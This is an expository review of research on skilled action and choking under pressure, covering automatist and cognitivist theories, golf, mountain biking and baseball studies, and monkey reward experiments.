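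Control is divided this way because some relationships are more stable than others. As Arsal and colleagues explain, the brakes on a familiar car respond in much the same way every day, so braking can become automatic, but traffic keeps presenting drivers with new problems. Shiffrin and Schneider found that only consistent practice makes a response automatic. Automatists use this finding to explain how skills become automatic, and defenders of Mesh can use it to explain why parts of them never do. In a later paper, *Memory systems and the control of skilled action*, Christensen, Sutton and Bicknell conclude that most skills do not fully automate and that declarative memory therefore contributes to them.

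Christensen and Bicknell (2022) argue in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* that, with experience, people develop ways of thinking that are specific to a skill and much faster than the general-purpose methods beginners have to rely on. An automatist might object that deliberate thought is too slow and clumsy to guide a fast action, but on their account this is true of beginners' thinking, not experts'. Bebko and colleagues (2005) studied people juggling three balls by bouncing them off the floor, and found that the jugglers' ability to cope with different balls or a sloping surface developed alongside their automatic control of the basic pattern. This is consistent with Christensen and Bicknell's claim and with Mesh, but it doesn't confirm Mesh, because the coping might itself have been automatic.

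The claim about difficulty is easier to test. Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013), in *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, had people drive with and without gusts of wind, and sometimes gave them a mental task to do at the same time. The extra task made drivers worse at keeping their position in the lane when there was wind, but better when there was none. The second result fits the automatist view. On Mesh, the first differs because unpredictable gusts created a problem that the drivers' routines could not handle alone. But these were ordinary drivers, and even Montero allows that ordinary driving can be automatic, so the experiment provides little evidence about professionals.

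Mesh can also explain why golfers putted no worse while listening for tones. A short putt on a flat indoor green, repeated many times, requires hardly any strategy, so there was little for the tones to disrupt. But a defender of Mesh could explain any result this way by judging a task's difficulty from whether distraction harmed performance. Medeiros-Ward and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance which condition would be harder.

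Sports also differ in how much their tasks vary. Christensen and Bicknell compare the high jump with competition bouldering. The structure of the high jump does not vary, and a single technique has dominated since the late 1960s. Boulderers face a new set of short climbs at every event and have four minutes to work out how to get up each one. At the 2021 world championships, competitors found six different ways up one climb. Elite boulderers often describe their sport as highly cognitive, and high jumpers do so less often. A theory of skill based mainly on one of these sports could easily be wrong about the other.

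### A mountain biker on a new bike

In *The Sense of Agency and Its Role in Strategic Control* (2015), Christensen, Bicknell and colleagues analysed a case that shows how the levels of control work together. Kath Bicknell, one of the researchers, had more than 15 years' experience of mountain biking. In October 2014 she went to Cairns, Australia, for the last round of a national race series, with a bike she had never ridden. The course included a rocky descent called Croc's Teeth.

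She got off the bike, looked at the possible routes, and tried one that went left before cutting back to the middle. She couldn't get back to the middle, so she put her foot down and walked back up. After talking to a friend, she chose a different point partway down to aim for, and on the next attempt she got down.

She chose to ride slowly on that run because she didn't yet know how the bike would behave, and a crash could have lost her the race. Riding slowly also let her test the bike, and in about seven metres of trail she learned that the brakes were strong, the suspension was smooth and the bike was stable.

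The researchers propose that she could use this information because she had a "causal control model", a representation of what affects what. Pressing the brake lever slows the bike, and its speed limits which lines the rider can take through the next corner. How much the bike slows also depends on the surface, the slope, the tyres, the brakes and where the rider puts her weight. Someone who represents these factors separately can work out that she is going too slowly to clear a rock because she braked too early, or that the tyres are slipping because the ground is loose. She can then change whichever factor is causing the problem. An automatic routine that depended on familiar cues would work less well, since the same pressure on the lever can have very different effects in different places.

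As Bicknell learned more about the bike, she rode more aggressively and looked further down the trail. She no longer had to think about the brakes, though she could have turned her attention back to them if they had started to fade. According to the theory, automatic processes handled many of the fine adjustments throughout. She finished fourth in that round.

Bicknell was mostly tracking the trail, the bike and what she could do on it, which is knowledge of her situation and abilities. But she also monitored her execution, such as whether she was braking hard enough for the next corner. Some riders notice very small differences. After a practice run at the 2013 world championships, where he went on to win bronze, Jared Graves raised his tyre pressure by one pound per square inch because he had felt the tyres squirm in a couple of fast sections.

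The case has obvious weaknesses as evidence. Bicknell was the rider, helped develop the theory, and wrote the notes the account is based on. She was also riding a new bike on a new trail, and automatists already accept that experts think in unfamiliar conditions. The researchers' best answer is that a mountain biker's conditions never stay familiar for long, because the weather changes, other riders wear down the track and everyone gets tired. If that is true of most skills, automatism may accurately describe only a small group of performances.

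In their 2022 paper, Wayne Christensen and Bicknell describe a ride on which Bicknell taught Christensen, who had some mountain biking experience but only a beginner's technique. He coped with new techniques, and then with a different bike, better than the classical theories predict. But he got one important technique wrong while believing he was doing it correctly, and Bicknell had to point out the mistake. So a rider can understand a problem well enough to solve much of it and still be wrong about what his own body is doing. Christensen and Bicknell call their evidence exploratory and say researchers should repeat such work with riders who do not know the theory.

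### A goal that directs attention

Bermúdez's attention-control account requires less of the performer than Mesh does. In his view, acting skilfully takes an intention that structures the performer's attention and stays active throughout the action. The intention could be a detailed plan or an image of the desired result, and it doesn't have to be in words.

He illustrates the need for it with a friendly game of football. His foot is sore, a dog is running around the pitch, there is a bottle of water beside the goal, and his friend Lucho has just scored for the other team. He has a practised response to each of these. He could take his shoe off, stroke the dog, have a drink, or chat to Lucho or punch him. He keeps playing because his aim of playing football makes the ball and the other players stand out. Keeping that aim in mind weakens all the temptations, so he doesn't have to resist each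 one separately.

People can carry on with a routine after losing track of their goal. Someone sets out for the sweet shop and ends up driving home. Bermúdez's most extreme example is utilisation behaviour, a condition often linked to frontal lobe damage. Patients comb their hair because they see a comb, whoever owns it, or undress and get into bed in a house they are visiting. They perform each routine competently, but they don't seem to choose it to serve any goal of their own.

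These patients are good evidence that automatic routines need something to direct them, but weaker evidence that a healthy person must make an effort to sustain a goal during a familiar action. The philosopher David Papineau thinks such effort is necessary only in competition. People also catch balls thrown to them without warning, apparently before forming any intention. Bermúdez doubts that such catches are actions in the full sense and would rather call them reactions. This protects his account partly by narrowing what counts as skilled action.

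Bermúdez's account changes how we should understand experts' amnesia. If the intention concerns the pass or the putt as a whole, experts should know what they were trying to do but be vague about the movements. Larry Bird's remark that he sometimes passed the ball before realising it may mean only that he was concentrating on the game and not on the details. Studies in which professional athletes kept diaries or recalled their matches also fit the account. Rugby players, for instance, said that concentrating harder on the task and trying harder were among the most effective ways to cope with pressure.

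He treats the batters' mistaken reports differently. He argues that "Keep your eyes on the ball" is a rule about what batters should do, so a club player who looks away is falling short of it, and the best batters come close to following it. This defends the rule well, but batters who believe they never look away are still wrong about their own eye movements. Their error is compatible with the attention-control account, which requires only that batters keep their attention on the task. For the same reason, the account gives little support to the idea that experts accurately monitor their own execution.

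Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that know-how is knowledge of facts, it doesn't follow that cognitivism is right, since people can use a fact without monitoring anything. On their view, a golfer may be able to express what she knows about putting only by demonstrating the stroke and saying "like this". Bermúdez thinks the amnesia studies are a problem for this view, because the experts in them described putting in general without needing to demonstrate anything.

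### Experts who keep changing their technique

Montero's argument from improvement has some support from sport psychology. John Toner and Aidan Moran use the term "continuous improvement" for the way some athletes keep getting better after becoming experts. Tiger Woods, for example, rebuilt his golf swing when he was already ranked first in the world. It is hard to see how he could have done so without paying attention to it.

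Arsal and colleagues describe an experiment with 18 expert golfers that Toner and Moran published in 2011. The golfers putted as well as before when they consciously adjusted a part of their technique they wanted to fix. This suggests that experts can attend to their own movements without performing worse if they choose which movements to attend to, rather than the experimenters.

The same experiment also produced some evidence for the automatist view. In another condition, the golfers made ten putts in silence and then reported any thoughts about the task they had been aware of. The whole group reported only 39, or about two each, and the most common was just to look at the target. Toner and Moran took this as a sign that the golfers were not controlling their strokes consciously. Arsal and colleagues object that the method differed from standard thinking aloud. Reports given after the tenth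 putt may well leave out most of what a golfer thought during the first nine.

Other researchers have asked athletes more broadly about their thinking. In 2014, Tadhg MacIntyre and colleagues proposed that elite athletes are also experts in metacognition, the knowledge and control of one's own thinking. MacIntyre and Moran had earlier interviewed elite canoeists about how they used mental imagery. In 2017, Lew Hardy and colleagues compared Olympic-sport athletes who had won major medals with others who had not. The medallists cared about mastering their sport as well as winning, while the others cared almost entirely about winning.

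These studies make it hard to believe that elite athletes get by without thinking about what they do, but they provide much less evidence about what happens during a performance. The samples are small because there are few elite athletes, and participants describe matches or whole careers from memory. Athletes have also been told for years to stay focused, which may be why they report doing so, just as batters report watching the ball. And a desire to master their sport could affect only how they train.

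### Thought in the gaps

In *Being-in-the-flow*, Bergamin (2016) defends Dreyfus by asking when experts think. He divides a sport or an art into "micro-tasks", such as bowling a ball or holding a balance. He argues that the thoughts Montero describes occur between these tasks, or during an easy one while the performer prepares for something harder. A ballet dancer may tell herself that she is going to nail the next balance while she crosses the stage, which she can do automatically. She then performs the balance without thinking about it.

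Montero and Bergamin give opposing explanations for Woods's poor results while he was rebuilding his swing, and both fit what happened. Montero says he played poorly because he did not yet have the swing he wanted. Bergamin says Woods was still an expert at golf but had become something like a novice at this stroke, and had to think about it until he had absorbed it. On this reading, experts use conscious attention to learn a new technique, and perform well with it once they can stop attending to it.

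Bergamin's argument also affects how we should interpret the study in which golfers thought aloud. Arsal and colleagues found that skilled golfers voiced more thoughts than less skilled ones, and that both groups voiced more on harder putts. They voiced more from about two metres than from one and, under higher stress, more when the ball was in a new position. A strict automatist would have expected the skilled golfers to have few thoughts on any putt. But each putt began when the golfer took a ball from a stand, and golfers spend most of the time between then and hitting the ball preparing. They could have done all their thinking before they moved the club.

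Bergamin does not defend everything Dreyfus said. He agrees with Montero that a great performance is unlike driving home on autopilot. A commuter's mind is elsewhere, but a jazz musician improvising at their best is too absorbed in the music to think about anything else. He calls the musician's kind of action "spontaneous" rather than automatic. He and the cognitivists therefore agree that experts often concentrate intensely, but disagree about whether this concentration includes thinking about what they are doing.

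The hardest cases for Bergamin are the short phrases that some performers say to themselves while acting. Montero used to whisper "stretch-lift-whoosh" as she danced. Bergamin, following John Sutton, calls such phrases "instructional nudges" and accepts that they occur during the action. He argues that they don't count against Dreyfus's view, because they hold the performer's attention on the task without describing any movement, and because the performer could do the same thing without them. The first reason works for a word like "whoosh". The second is not enough, because people can do many things without thinking and still sometimes do them better with a thought.

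It is also unclear how long a gap has to be. Bergamin allows that in dance or basketball it may last only an instant. If so, he can say afterwards that almost any thought occurred in a gap, and no report of thinking could count against his view. Elsewhere he says that the moment of hitting a baseball includes waiting for the pitch. But batters have time to think while they wait, so those thoughts would occur within the moment of action.

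### An experiment that could separate the views

Showing that distraction harms experts would not decide between Bergamin and Mesh. Bergamin would also expect distraction to spoil a difficult action, because absorption requires concentration. They differ on whether, during a single action, experts notice how it is going, work out why and change their plan.

Researchers could test this in a simulator by having expert riders go down a familiar trail and secretly weakening the brakes halfway. Mesh predicts that the riders would change their speed or line on the same run, and could say straight afterwards that the brakes had faded, rather than the ground becoming slippery. They should also adjust less well while holding a string of digits in memory. If Bergamin is right, riders should either absorb the change without knowing what it was, or lose their rhythm and recover it only after a break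 in which they can think. The researchers would need to decide beforehand how long such a break must be. The driving study by Medeiros-Ward and colleagues is a step towards this experiment, but drivers can hold a lane against the wind by steering more carefully, without working out a new plan.

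## Why skilled people fail under pressure

The golfers who said "stop" at the end of each stroke monitored themselves because an experimenter had asked them to. Nobody asks experts to do this in competition, so self-monitoring can explain their failures there only if something else triggers it. Pressure is the obvious candidate. A golfer trying to win a tournament may start checking every part of her stroke and putt worse because of it. But she may also putt worse because she is thinking about what will happen if she misses, in which case her failure is not evidence about self-monitoring.

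Professionals fail more often when the stakes are high. *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a human example from American football. Between 2001 and 2019, kickers made 75% of field goals from 40 to 55 yards in the regular season, but only 66% when less than two minutes remained and the kick would tie or win the game. Other records are harder to interpret. In 1984 Roy Baumeister and Andrew Steinhilber reported that home teams in baseball and basketball tended to lose the deciding game of a championship series, although they won most of their other home games. Later researchers found something similar in golf and ice hockey, but Barry Schlenker and colleagues did not find the pattern in baseball when they reanalysed the records in 1995. Results alone also can't show what the players were paying attention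 to.

### Two routes from pressure to failure

The explicit monitoring account goes back to another 1984 paper, in which Baumeister defined choking as performing worse when circumstances, such as a prize, a rival or an audience, make it more important to perform well. On his account, pressure raises the performer's arousal and makes her realise that the movement has to come out right. She becomes self-conscious and tries to check and control how her muscles work together. She doesn't consciously know enough about this coordination to control it well, so her efforts disrupt a routine that would have worked without them.

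In 1992 the psychologist Rich Masters revised this explanation. He proposed that a performer under pressure starts to think about how she is carrying out the skill, and tries to control it with the rules she learned as a beginner, such as keeping her head still. He called this reinvestment. Baumeister thought conscious control fails because the performer knows too little about her movements, but in Masters's account she can attempt it only because she knows some rules. A person who never learned any should therefore be unlikely to choke under pressure.

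Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr, who named the explicit monitoring account in 2001, mostly followed Baumeister. They thought the damage comes from attending to the steps of the skill, whether or not the performer has rules to apply. Attention breaks a smooth procedure into separate pieces, and the performer can make an error each time she has to start one. They also disagreed with Masters about training. They expected someone who practises while feeling self-conscious to get used to the feeling, whereas on Masters's theory she may just collect more rules to reinvest.

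According to the distraction account, pressure makes the performer worry about the result, and the worries take up working memory she needs for the task, so she controls it less well. *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, by Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain, describes two later versions by Michael Eysenck and colleagues. In processing efficiency theory, worry also prompts people to try harder, and performance drops only if the extra effort can't make up for the lost capacity. Attentional control theory adds that a threat makes it harder to ignore irrelevant things, so a frightened performer can lose track of what she is doing even when she has working memory to spare.

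Pressure might make performers monitor their skill too closely, or it might make them worry and give the skill too little attention. Beilock and Carr suggested that both explanations could be right, but for different skills. A practised putt hardly uses working memory, so worry should do little harm, but self-monitoring should do a lot. Mental arithmetic depends on working memory, so worry should badly disrupt it. In later work with Rob Gray, Beilock pointed out that both kinds of skill are found in sport and in schoolwork. A quarterback needs working memory to choose between receivers, while a child who knows her times tables may not need it to multiply.

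### Beginners, rules and a game with two rods

Baumeister ran six experiments, several of which used a roll-up game. The player spreads two sloping metal rods to make a ball roll uphill between them, then tries to drop it into a high-scoring hole. In three experiments, he made people pay more attention to their own performance, for example by having them concentrate on their hands, and they scored worse. In the other three, he put people under pressure with competition, a cash prize or an audience, and they also did worse.

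These results are consistent with the idea that pressure harms performance by increasing attention to oneself, but they don't establish it. Self-attention and pressure can each harm performance, but pressure might do so without increasing self-attention. The roll-up game is also an odd choice for studying how automatic skill breaks down, since few people have had much practice at it.

Baumeister also found that people who were not usually self-conscious choked more than people who were, perhaps because self-conscious people were used to the feeling. But when later researchers filmed 66 people shooting basketball free throws for money in front of an audience, the more self-conscious people were more likely to choke. The explicit monitoring account can explain this too, if such people are quicker to turn their attention on themselves. Because the account can explain either result, neither gives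 it much support.

Masters tested his version by controlling what people knew about technique. He had 40 beginners each practise 400 putts. Some studied written instructions, while others called out random letters as they putted, to stop them from working out rules of their own. They then all putted again, most of them under stress, with money at stake and an expert supposedly judging them. Stress harmed the putting of those who had learned rules, but those who had called out letters kept improving.

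*Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress* points out that the people who had learned to putt while calling out letters stopped calling them for the stress test, so they might have improved simply because the task had become easier. Masters ran a further experiment on why putting improves when learners drop the second task, and concluded that dropping it frees up their attention. But in the same paper that raised the objection, some learners kept calling letters under stress and also continued to improve, so the easier task does not explain the whole effect. People who have learned to putt while talking to themselves may also be less bothered by the worried talk that stress produces, which would support the distraction account.

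If reinvestment causes choking, people who are prone to it should choke more. Masters and colleagues built a 20-item questionnaire, the Reinvestment Scale, from existing personality tests. Among people who had learned to putt, high scorers did worse under pressure than low scorers. Among university squash and tennis players, people who knew the players rated high scorers as more likely to choke. On a simple rod-tracing task, stress made no difference to either group, and Masters suggested that the task was too simple to give anyone much to reinvest.

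Some items on the scale are about how much people dwell on things that have upset them. A person who agrees with these items may well be inclined to control her movements consciously, but she is also likely to worry, and either tendency could explain her choking.

### Learning to putt in front of a camera

Beilock and Carr's training study is the best-known evidence that self-monitoring causes choking. According to Scientific American, they trained 54 novice golfers in three ways. One group practised normally, and another practised while listening for a particular word in a recorded list, as a distraction. The researchers filmed the third group and told them that a golf professional would critique their putting.

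After training, the golfers made 18 putts with nothing at stake and then 18 under pressure. For the pressure test, the researchers offered each golfer $5 for improving by 20%, provided a partner also improved, and said the partner already had. The group that had practised normally got worse, and their putts finished an average of 2.21 cm further from the target. The group that had practised with the word task also got worse, but the group that had practised on camera did not.

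This result would be expected if pressure harms putting by making people self-conscious, because only the filmed golfers had practiced while self-conscious. If distraction were the cause, practice with the word task should have helped. In a further experiment, pressure early in training improved people's putting, which also fits the self-consciousness explanation, since beginners have to attend to the stroke anyway.

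But the filmed golfers had also spent the whole session expecting an expert to judge them, so a $5 bet may have worried them less. Listening for a word is poor preparation for worrying, because people don't much mind missing one. The training could have protected the filmed golfers either by getting them used to self-monitoring or by making them worry less.

The drop was small. Christensen and colleagues point out that the normally trained golfers putted about as well under pressure as they had in the 18 putts before the low-pressure test. The participants had also learned to putt that day, though psychologists routinely cite the study in discussions of experts.

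In a 2004 study of experienced baseball players, Rob Gray came closer to observing self-monitoring under pressure. The players swung at simulated pitches on a screen and, whenever they heard a tone, said whether the bat was moving up or down. In another condition, they said whether the tone was high or low. When Gray offered them $20 for improving by 15% and told them the same story about a partner, they batted worse. They also got better at judging the direction of the bat, but no better at judging the tone.

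The players seemed to know more about their swings when they were under pressure, which counts against the view that pressure causes only worry. But this doesn't show that paying attention to their swings made them miss. A batter who starts missing has a good reason to pay attention to his swing, so the attention may have been a result of the bad batting.

### Arithmetic and worry

Beilock and her colleagues themselves favour the distraction account for mathematics. They used modular arithmetic, which few students have met before. To judge whether 51 ≡ 19 (mod 4), a person subtracts 19 from 51 and checks whether the result divides exactly by 4. The result is 32, so the statement is true. Pressure harmed performance only on problems with large numbers and borrowing, where people must remember intermediate results while they work out the next step.

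The researchers then had people solve some problems once, some twice and some 50 times before a high-pressure test. Under pressure, people did worse on the difficult problems they had seen only once or twice, but not on the ones they had practised 50 times. DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues (2011) use Logan's theory to explain that people who remember an answer don't need working memory to calculate it, so worry doesn't disrupt their performance.

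Beilock and Carr also found that pressure hurt the performance of students with a large working memory more than that of students with a small one. Those with a large working memory normally did better because they could use demanding methods, and pressure took that advantage away. Excessive self-monitoring does not easily explain this pattern, so for arithmetic the evidence fairly clearly favours distraction as the explanation.

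Well-practised arithmetic raises a problem for the explicit monitoring account. If attention disrupts whatever has become automatic, one might expect pressure to make people worse at recalling answers they know by heart. A defender can reply that recalling an answer takes a single step, which attention can't break into pieces. This reply is reasonable, but it limits the account to skills with several steps.

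DeCaro and colleagues tried to produce the two kinds of failure separately. They created "outcome pressure" with a $10 prize and the usual partner, and "monitoring pressure" by filming people and telling them that students and professors would watch. Outcome pressure made people worse at sorting items by a rule they could state, which uses working memory. It didn't affect their performance on two tasks that seem to depend on procedural knowledge, one of which was sorting items by a pattern too complicated to put into words. Monitoring pressure made people worse at those two tasks but not at sorting by a rule.

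On its own, this result strongly supports the idea of two routes, but it conflicts with earlier studies. The outcome pressure was almost the same as the pressure Beilock and Carr had used on their golfers, and Gray on his batters. In those studies, it harmed supposedly automatic skills, which the researchers attributed to self-monitoring, whereas here it did not harm such skills and the researchers took it to cause distraction. Christensen and colleagues conclude that nobody can rely on any of these pressure results until someone explains the conflict. One possible explanation is that putting and batting need more working memory than Beilock and Gray assumed, in which case distraction may have caused those failures too.

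The effects may also be fragile. Other researchers tried to reproduce choking online in both modular arithmetic and golf putting, with participants running the sessions themselves. Money and mock recordings did not produce the expected choking in either task. Perhaps people at home did not feel much pressure.

### How far the laboratory is from a tournament

Christensen and colleagues doubt that most of these experiments are about choking. Gray's batters faced between 300 and 500 simulated pitches at only two speeds. Like the short indoor putts, this task was easy enough that experts had attention to spare. The tones didn't harm their batting, but they might harm a batter's performance against a good pitcher in a close game.

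The pressure was also mild compared with taking the last penalty in a shoot-out, since the golfers risked only missing out on $5 and disappointing a partner they had never met. When some economists offered people prizes that were very large compared with their normal income, performance often declined, but those experiments did not measure what people attended to. The partner story also gives people much more to fear than to hope for, because the best a golfer can do is match her partner, and if she fails they both lose the prize. Christensen and colleagues suggest trying a $50 prize, an easier target and no partner, and think people might then do better than usual.

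The pattern of failure also differs between the laboratory, where pressure slightly harms the performance of whole groups, and sport, where most people cope on most occasions and a few collapse. Denise Hill and colleagues, who consulted sport psychologists, propose reserving the word "choking" for a significant or catastrophic drop in performance. Christensen and colleagues argue that severe failures may have different causes from small ones, including fear that interferes directly with movement, and giving up to avoid embarrassment. Papineau makes a similar distinction, accepting that self-focus causes the yips, in which a golfer's stroke jerks or freezes, but rejecting it as an explanation of choking.

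Christensen and colleagues also ask why an expert would choose to monitor her movements under pressure. Experienced golfers know a lot about technique, but they also know what they attend to when they play well. A golfer who knows that she putts best while thinking about the path of the ball has good reason to do so under pressure. The explicit monitoring account needs to explain what overrides this knowledge. One answer Christensen and colleagues consider is that threats attract attention, and a golfer who fears a bad stroke will find the stroke itself threatening.

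When researchers ask athletes why they choked, most describe distraction and few mention attending to their movements. Three groups, led by Daniel Gucciardi, Denise Hill and Raôul Oudejans, found this independently. In Hill's study, the people who choked tended to expect too much of themselves and to prepare less thoroughly. One person who coped well said they enjoyed feeling nervous on the first tee because it helped them concentrate. Five of those who choked believed that attending to their movements had sometimes stopped things from getting even worse.

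The interviews are better evidence about explicit monitoring than they would be about an automatic process, because monitoring is supposed to be conscious and an athlete who was doing it should have had some chance of noticing. But athletes are often wrong about their own performance, as the cricket batters were about their eyes. The interviews also depend on memory, and a player may remember the fear of losing long after forgetting a brief thought about her wrists.

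### Does monitoring account for the drop?

To show that pressure harms performance through self-monitoring, researchers have to measure all three in the same people. Statisticians call this a test of mediation. Let X be 0 without pressure and 1 with it, let M be how much a person monitors her movements, and let Y be her error. In the simplest model,

M = i + aX

Y = j + c′X + bM

where i and j are constants. Here a is the amount by which pressure increases monitoring, and b is the extra error that goes with each unit of monitoring when pressure stays the same. Putting the first equation into the second shows that the total effect of pressure on error is c′ + ab. The part that runs through monitoring is ab, and c′ covers every other route.

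Suppose that pressure raises a golfer's monitoring score by 2 points, that each point adds half a centimetre of error, and that her putts finish 2.5 cm further from the hole. Monitoring then accounts for 1 cm of the drop in accuracy, and something else accounts for the other 1.5 cm. If monitoring added no error, pressure could double her monitoring without making her putts less accurate as a result.

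*Conscious motor processing and the pressure-performance relationship* (Sullivan, Uiga and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 29 studies, with 904 participants, that put people under pressure and measured their performance and conscious processing of movement. Pressure increased this processing in 64% of the 56 relevant results, which is reasonable evidence that a, the effect of pressure on conscious processing, is above zero. The percentage was much higher for everyday tasks like walking and balancing (79%) than for sport (48%).

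There is little evidence on whether increased conscious processing affects performance. Only six of the studies examined whether the people whose conscious processing increased were also the ones whose performance changed. Of the 12 results they reported, 42% showed a link. The figure was 20% in sport and zero among expert athletes, though both figures are based on very few results.

Only two studies formally tested what mediates the drop in performance under pressure, and neither found that conscious processing did. In a study of tennis serves by Chris Englert and Raôul Oudejans, distraction mediated the drop. In a putting study by Andrew Cooke and colleagues, heart rate and effort did, though neither the distraction account nor the self-monitoring account gives them a central role.

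These percentages give a small study's result as much weight as a large one's, and several results may come from the same people. The studies had 30 participants on average, which is few for detecting an indirect effect, so failing to find one is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Sullivan and colleagues also left out studies that changed how people learned the skill, some of which found mediation.

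Monitoring is also difficult to measure. Questionnaires rely on memory. Some researchers infer conscious control when people start to move more like beginners, but someone walking along a high platform might move stiffly out of fear. Judgements like the one Gray asked his batters to make are a more direct measure, and only 38% of the results from such tasks showed more monitoring under pressure. Sullivan and colleagues suggest that these judgements may concern the wrong part of the movement. For example, a golfer who is concentrating on her grip may not know how high the club is.

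The review supports a narrower claim than Baumeister and Masters made. Pressure often makes people think about their movements, but researchers have not shown that this is usually why people fail.

### Monkeys and jackpots

If monkeys also choke, then at least some choking must happen without remembered coaching advice or thoughts about press coverage. *Under pressure*, a review of high-stakes behaviour in humans and other species, names coordinated movement as one of the first places to look for choking, because so much of the research on people concerns sport.

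Smoulder and colleagues trained three rhesus monkeys to move a cursor to a small target by reaching quickly and accurately. A cue at the start of each attempt showed the monkey how much it could win. On 5% of attempts the prize was a "jackpot", ten times the medium reward. All three monkeys succeeded more often for large rewards than for small ones, but their success rates fell by 25.2%, 9.6% and 17.2% when the prize went from large to jackpot. Practice did not eliminate this drop, and one monkey choked in all 11 of its sessions.

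In two further tests, both on a single monkey, a large reward that came as rarely as the jackpot caused a drop of only 4.1%, and a jackpot-sized reward that came often caused a drop of 4.5%. Neither drop was statistically significant, so neither surprise nor the size of the prize explains the failures on its own.

The monkeys mostly failed on jackpots by stopping short. As the reward increased, the fast initial part of the reach covered less of the distance, and the monkeys took longer to home in on the target. This caution helped when they would otherwise have overshot carelessly, but on jackpots they became so careful that they often ran out of time. Smoulder and colleagues think explicit monitoring fits this best, since someone who monitors a movement too closely may rely too much on what they can see of it. But all three monkeys also tended to make more false starts on jackpot attempts,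 which looks more like overexcitement than caution.

Relying on vision is not the same as self-monitoring. The monkeys could see only the cursor and the target, not their hands, so they may have been concentrating on where the cursor was going. Slowing down is also an ordinary way to hit a small target accurately. The monkeys seem to have slowed down too much, but they could have done so without paying attention to how their arms were moving.

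In *A neural basis of choking under pressure* (2024), Smoulder, Marino and colleagues recorded activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that prepares and controls movements, in three monkeys doing the same kind of task. They focused on the moments around the signal to move, when the monkey knew the target and the reward but had not started to reach or had only just started. They considered three explanations for choking. The motor cortex might get a weaker reward signal when the reward is a jackpot. Its activity might become more erratic. Or larger rewards might push its activity towards the best state for preparing the reach, and a jackpot might push it past that state.

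Across the population of neurons, activity related to reward kept changing in the same direction as rewards increased, all the way up to the jackpot. Activity became more erratic with higher rewards in only one of the monkeys. The neurons distinguished one target from another more clearly at the reward sizes where the monkeys succeeded more often. The patterns of activity for different directions moved further apart as rewards went from small to large, then moved back together for jackpots. Within each size of reward, the patterns also tended to be less distinct before reaches that stopped short than before successful ones.

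An unusually large prize seems to impair the preparation of a movement, when there is still little movement to monitor. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people choke by interfering with the steps of a skill as they perform it. Smoulder and colleagues suggest that a monkey might focus so hard on the signal to go, or on holding still, that it prepares the reach less well. They say their result is perhaps closest to excessive self-monitoring, but that it would be "far too much" to claim they had settled the matter. They recorded brain activity without altering it, so the blurred patterns may reflect another process that causes the failures.

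The monkeys' failures are stronger evidence against Masters's theory as a complete explanation than against Baumeister's. The monkeys had no stated rules to reinvest, but they might have attended to their own movements without putting anything into words. Neither study's results require that explanation, though. A large reward could disturb the motor cortex directly, perhaps through chemicals such as dopamine, without self-monitoring or worry. Some human failures may happen the same way, whatever the person is thinking about at the time.

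### Telling monitoring from worry

One way to separate the self-focus and distraction accounts is to induce each state deliberately. In *Choking under pressure in externally-paced skill anticipation*, Döll (2024) assigned 80 people to four groups and tested how well they predicted what was about to happen. One group faced a mirror, which makes people more aware of themselves. Another listened to recordings of worried thoughts that are common under pressure, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The distracted groups did not do significantly worse than the others. However, hearing someone else's worries may not be very worrying, and a design like this can show only the effects of self-focus and distraction, not which of them pressure causes.

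Another approach is to apply pressure and then block one of the possible routes to failure. In 1997, Brian Lewis and Darwyn Linder had people putt under pressure while counting backwards. The counting reduced choking. Psychologists generally take this as support for explicit monitoring, because counting should have made people putt worse if worry had already filled their working memory. But counting backwards also makes it hard to worry in words, so it could have helped by blocking either route.

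A better experiment would make the task easier to think about, without giving people anything extra to do. Golfers who compete regularly, including some who have choked before, would putt on a sloping green from a different spot each time, sometimes for practice and sometimes for a place in a team. On half of the putts, a projector would mark the line the ball should start on and show how hard to hit it. If pressure harms putting by using up working memory, it should harm the unmarked putts most, because the golfer has to read the slope. If it harms putting by turning attention to the stroke, it should harm marked and unmarked putts equally.

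The golfers would also wear goggles that go dark as the club meets the ball. After one putt, without warning, the experimenter would ask how far back the club had gone and what had been on the golfer's mind, then compare the first answer with a motion recording. Each golfer would answer only once, because anyone who expected the question would start to watch their stroke. Half would answer in practice and half with the place at stake. The question would have to follow the first putt of a round, before any misses could draw attention to the stroke. On the explicit monitoring account, golfers under pressure should describe their strokes more accurately than golfers in practice, and those who describe them best should show the largest drop in putting accuracy. If golfers under pressure putt worse even with the line marked, know no more about their strokes than golfers in practice and report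 no particular worries, then neither account explains the failure, and the monkey findings may explain it better.

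## Whether attending to one's own movements harms performance

Pressure affects a performer's heart rate, worries and effort all at once. To isolate the effect of self-monitoring, researchers leave out the pressure and give people an extra task that directs their attention, as with the golfers who said "stop" or listened for tones.

### Novices and experts

The football experiment by Beilock and colleagues shows the usual pattern most clearly. Ten experienced players, who had played competitively for an average of 13 years, and ten novices dribbled past six cones as fast as they could, using one foot at a time. In one condition they heard a tone at an unpredictable moment and said whether they had just touched the ball with the inside or the outside of the foot. In the other they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" whenever they heard it. All of them were right-footed.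 Their average times, in seconds, were:

| | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, right foot | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novices, left foot | 9.30 | 10.47 |
| Experienced players, right foot | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced players, left foot | 7.01 | 8.21 |

Attending to the foot slowed the experienced players by 1.83 seconds with the right foot and sped them up by 1.20 seconds with the left. While doing this, they were faster with their weaker foot than with their better one. The question about the foot can't simply have been harder than listening for a word, because then it should have slowed these players with both feet. But each average comes from ten people making two runs, and the effects are surprisingly large for such a small change in instructions.

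Sian Beilock found the same crossover in putting in 2004, with 18 novices and 18 experienced golfers. When the golfers tried to keep the club head straight and said "straight" as it met the ball, novices putted better than when they listened for tones, and experienced golfers putted worse. In Rob Gray's 2004 baseball study, as described by Luan and Mirifar (2021) in *The Effect of Attentional Direction on Sub-Stages of Preparing for Motor Skill*, novices batted better when judging the direction of the bat than when judging the pitch of a tone, while experts batted worse. In *Attentional Focus, Dispositional Reinvestment, and Skilled Motor Performance Under Pressure* (Jackson, Ashford and Norsworthy, 2006), 34 experienced field hockey players dribbled fastest while making up random letters and slowest while keeping track of which way their left hand was turned.

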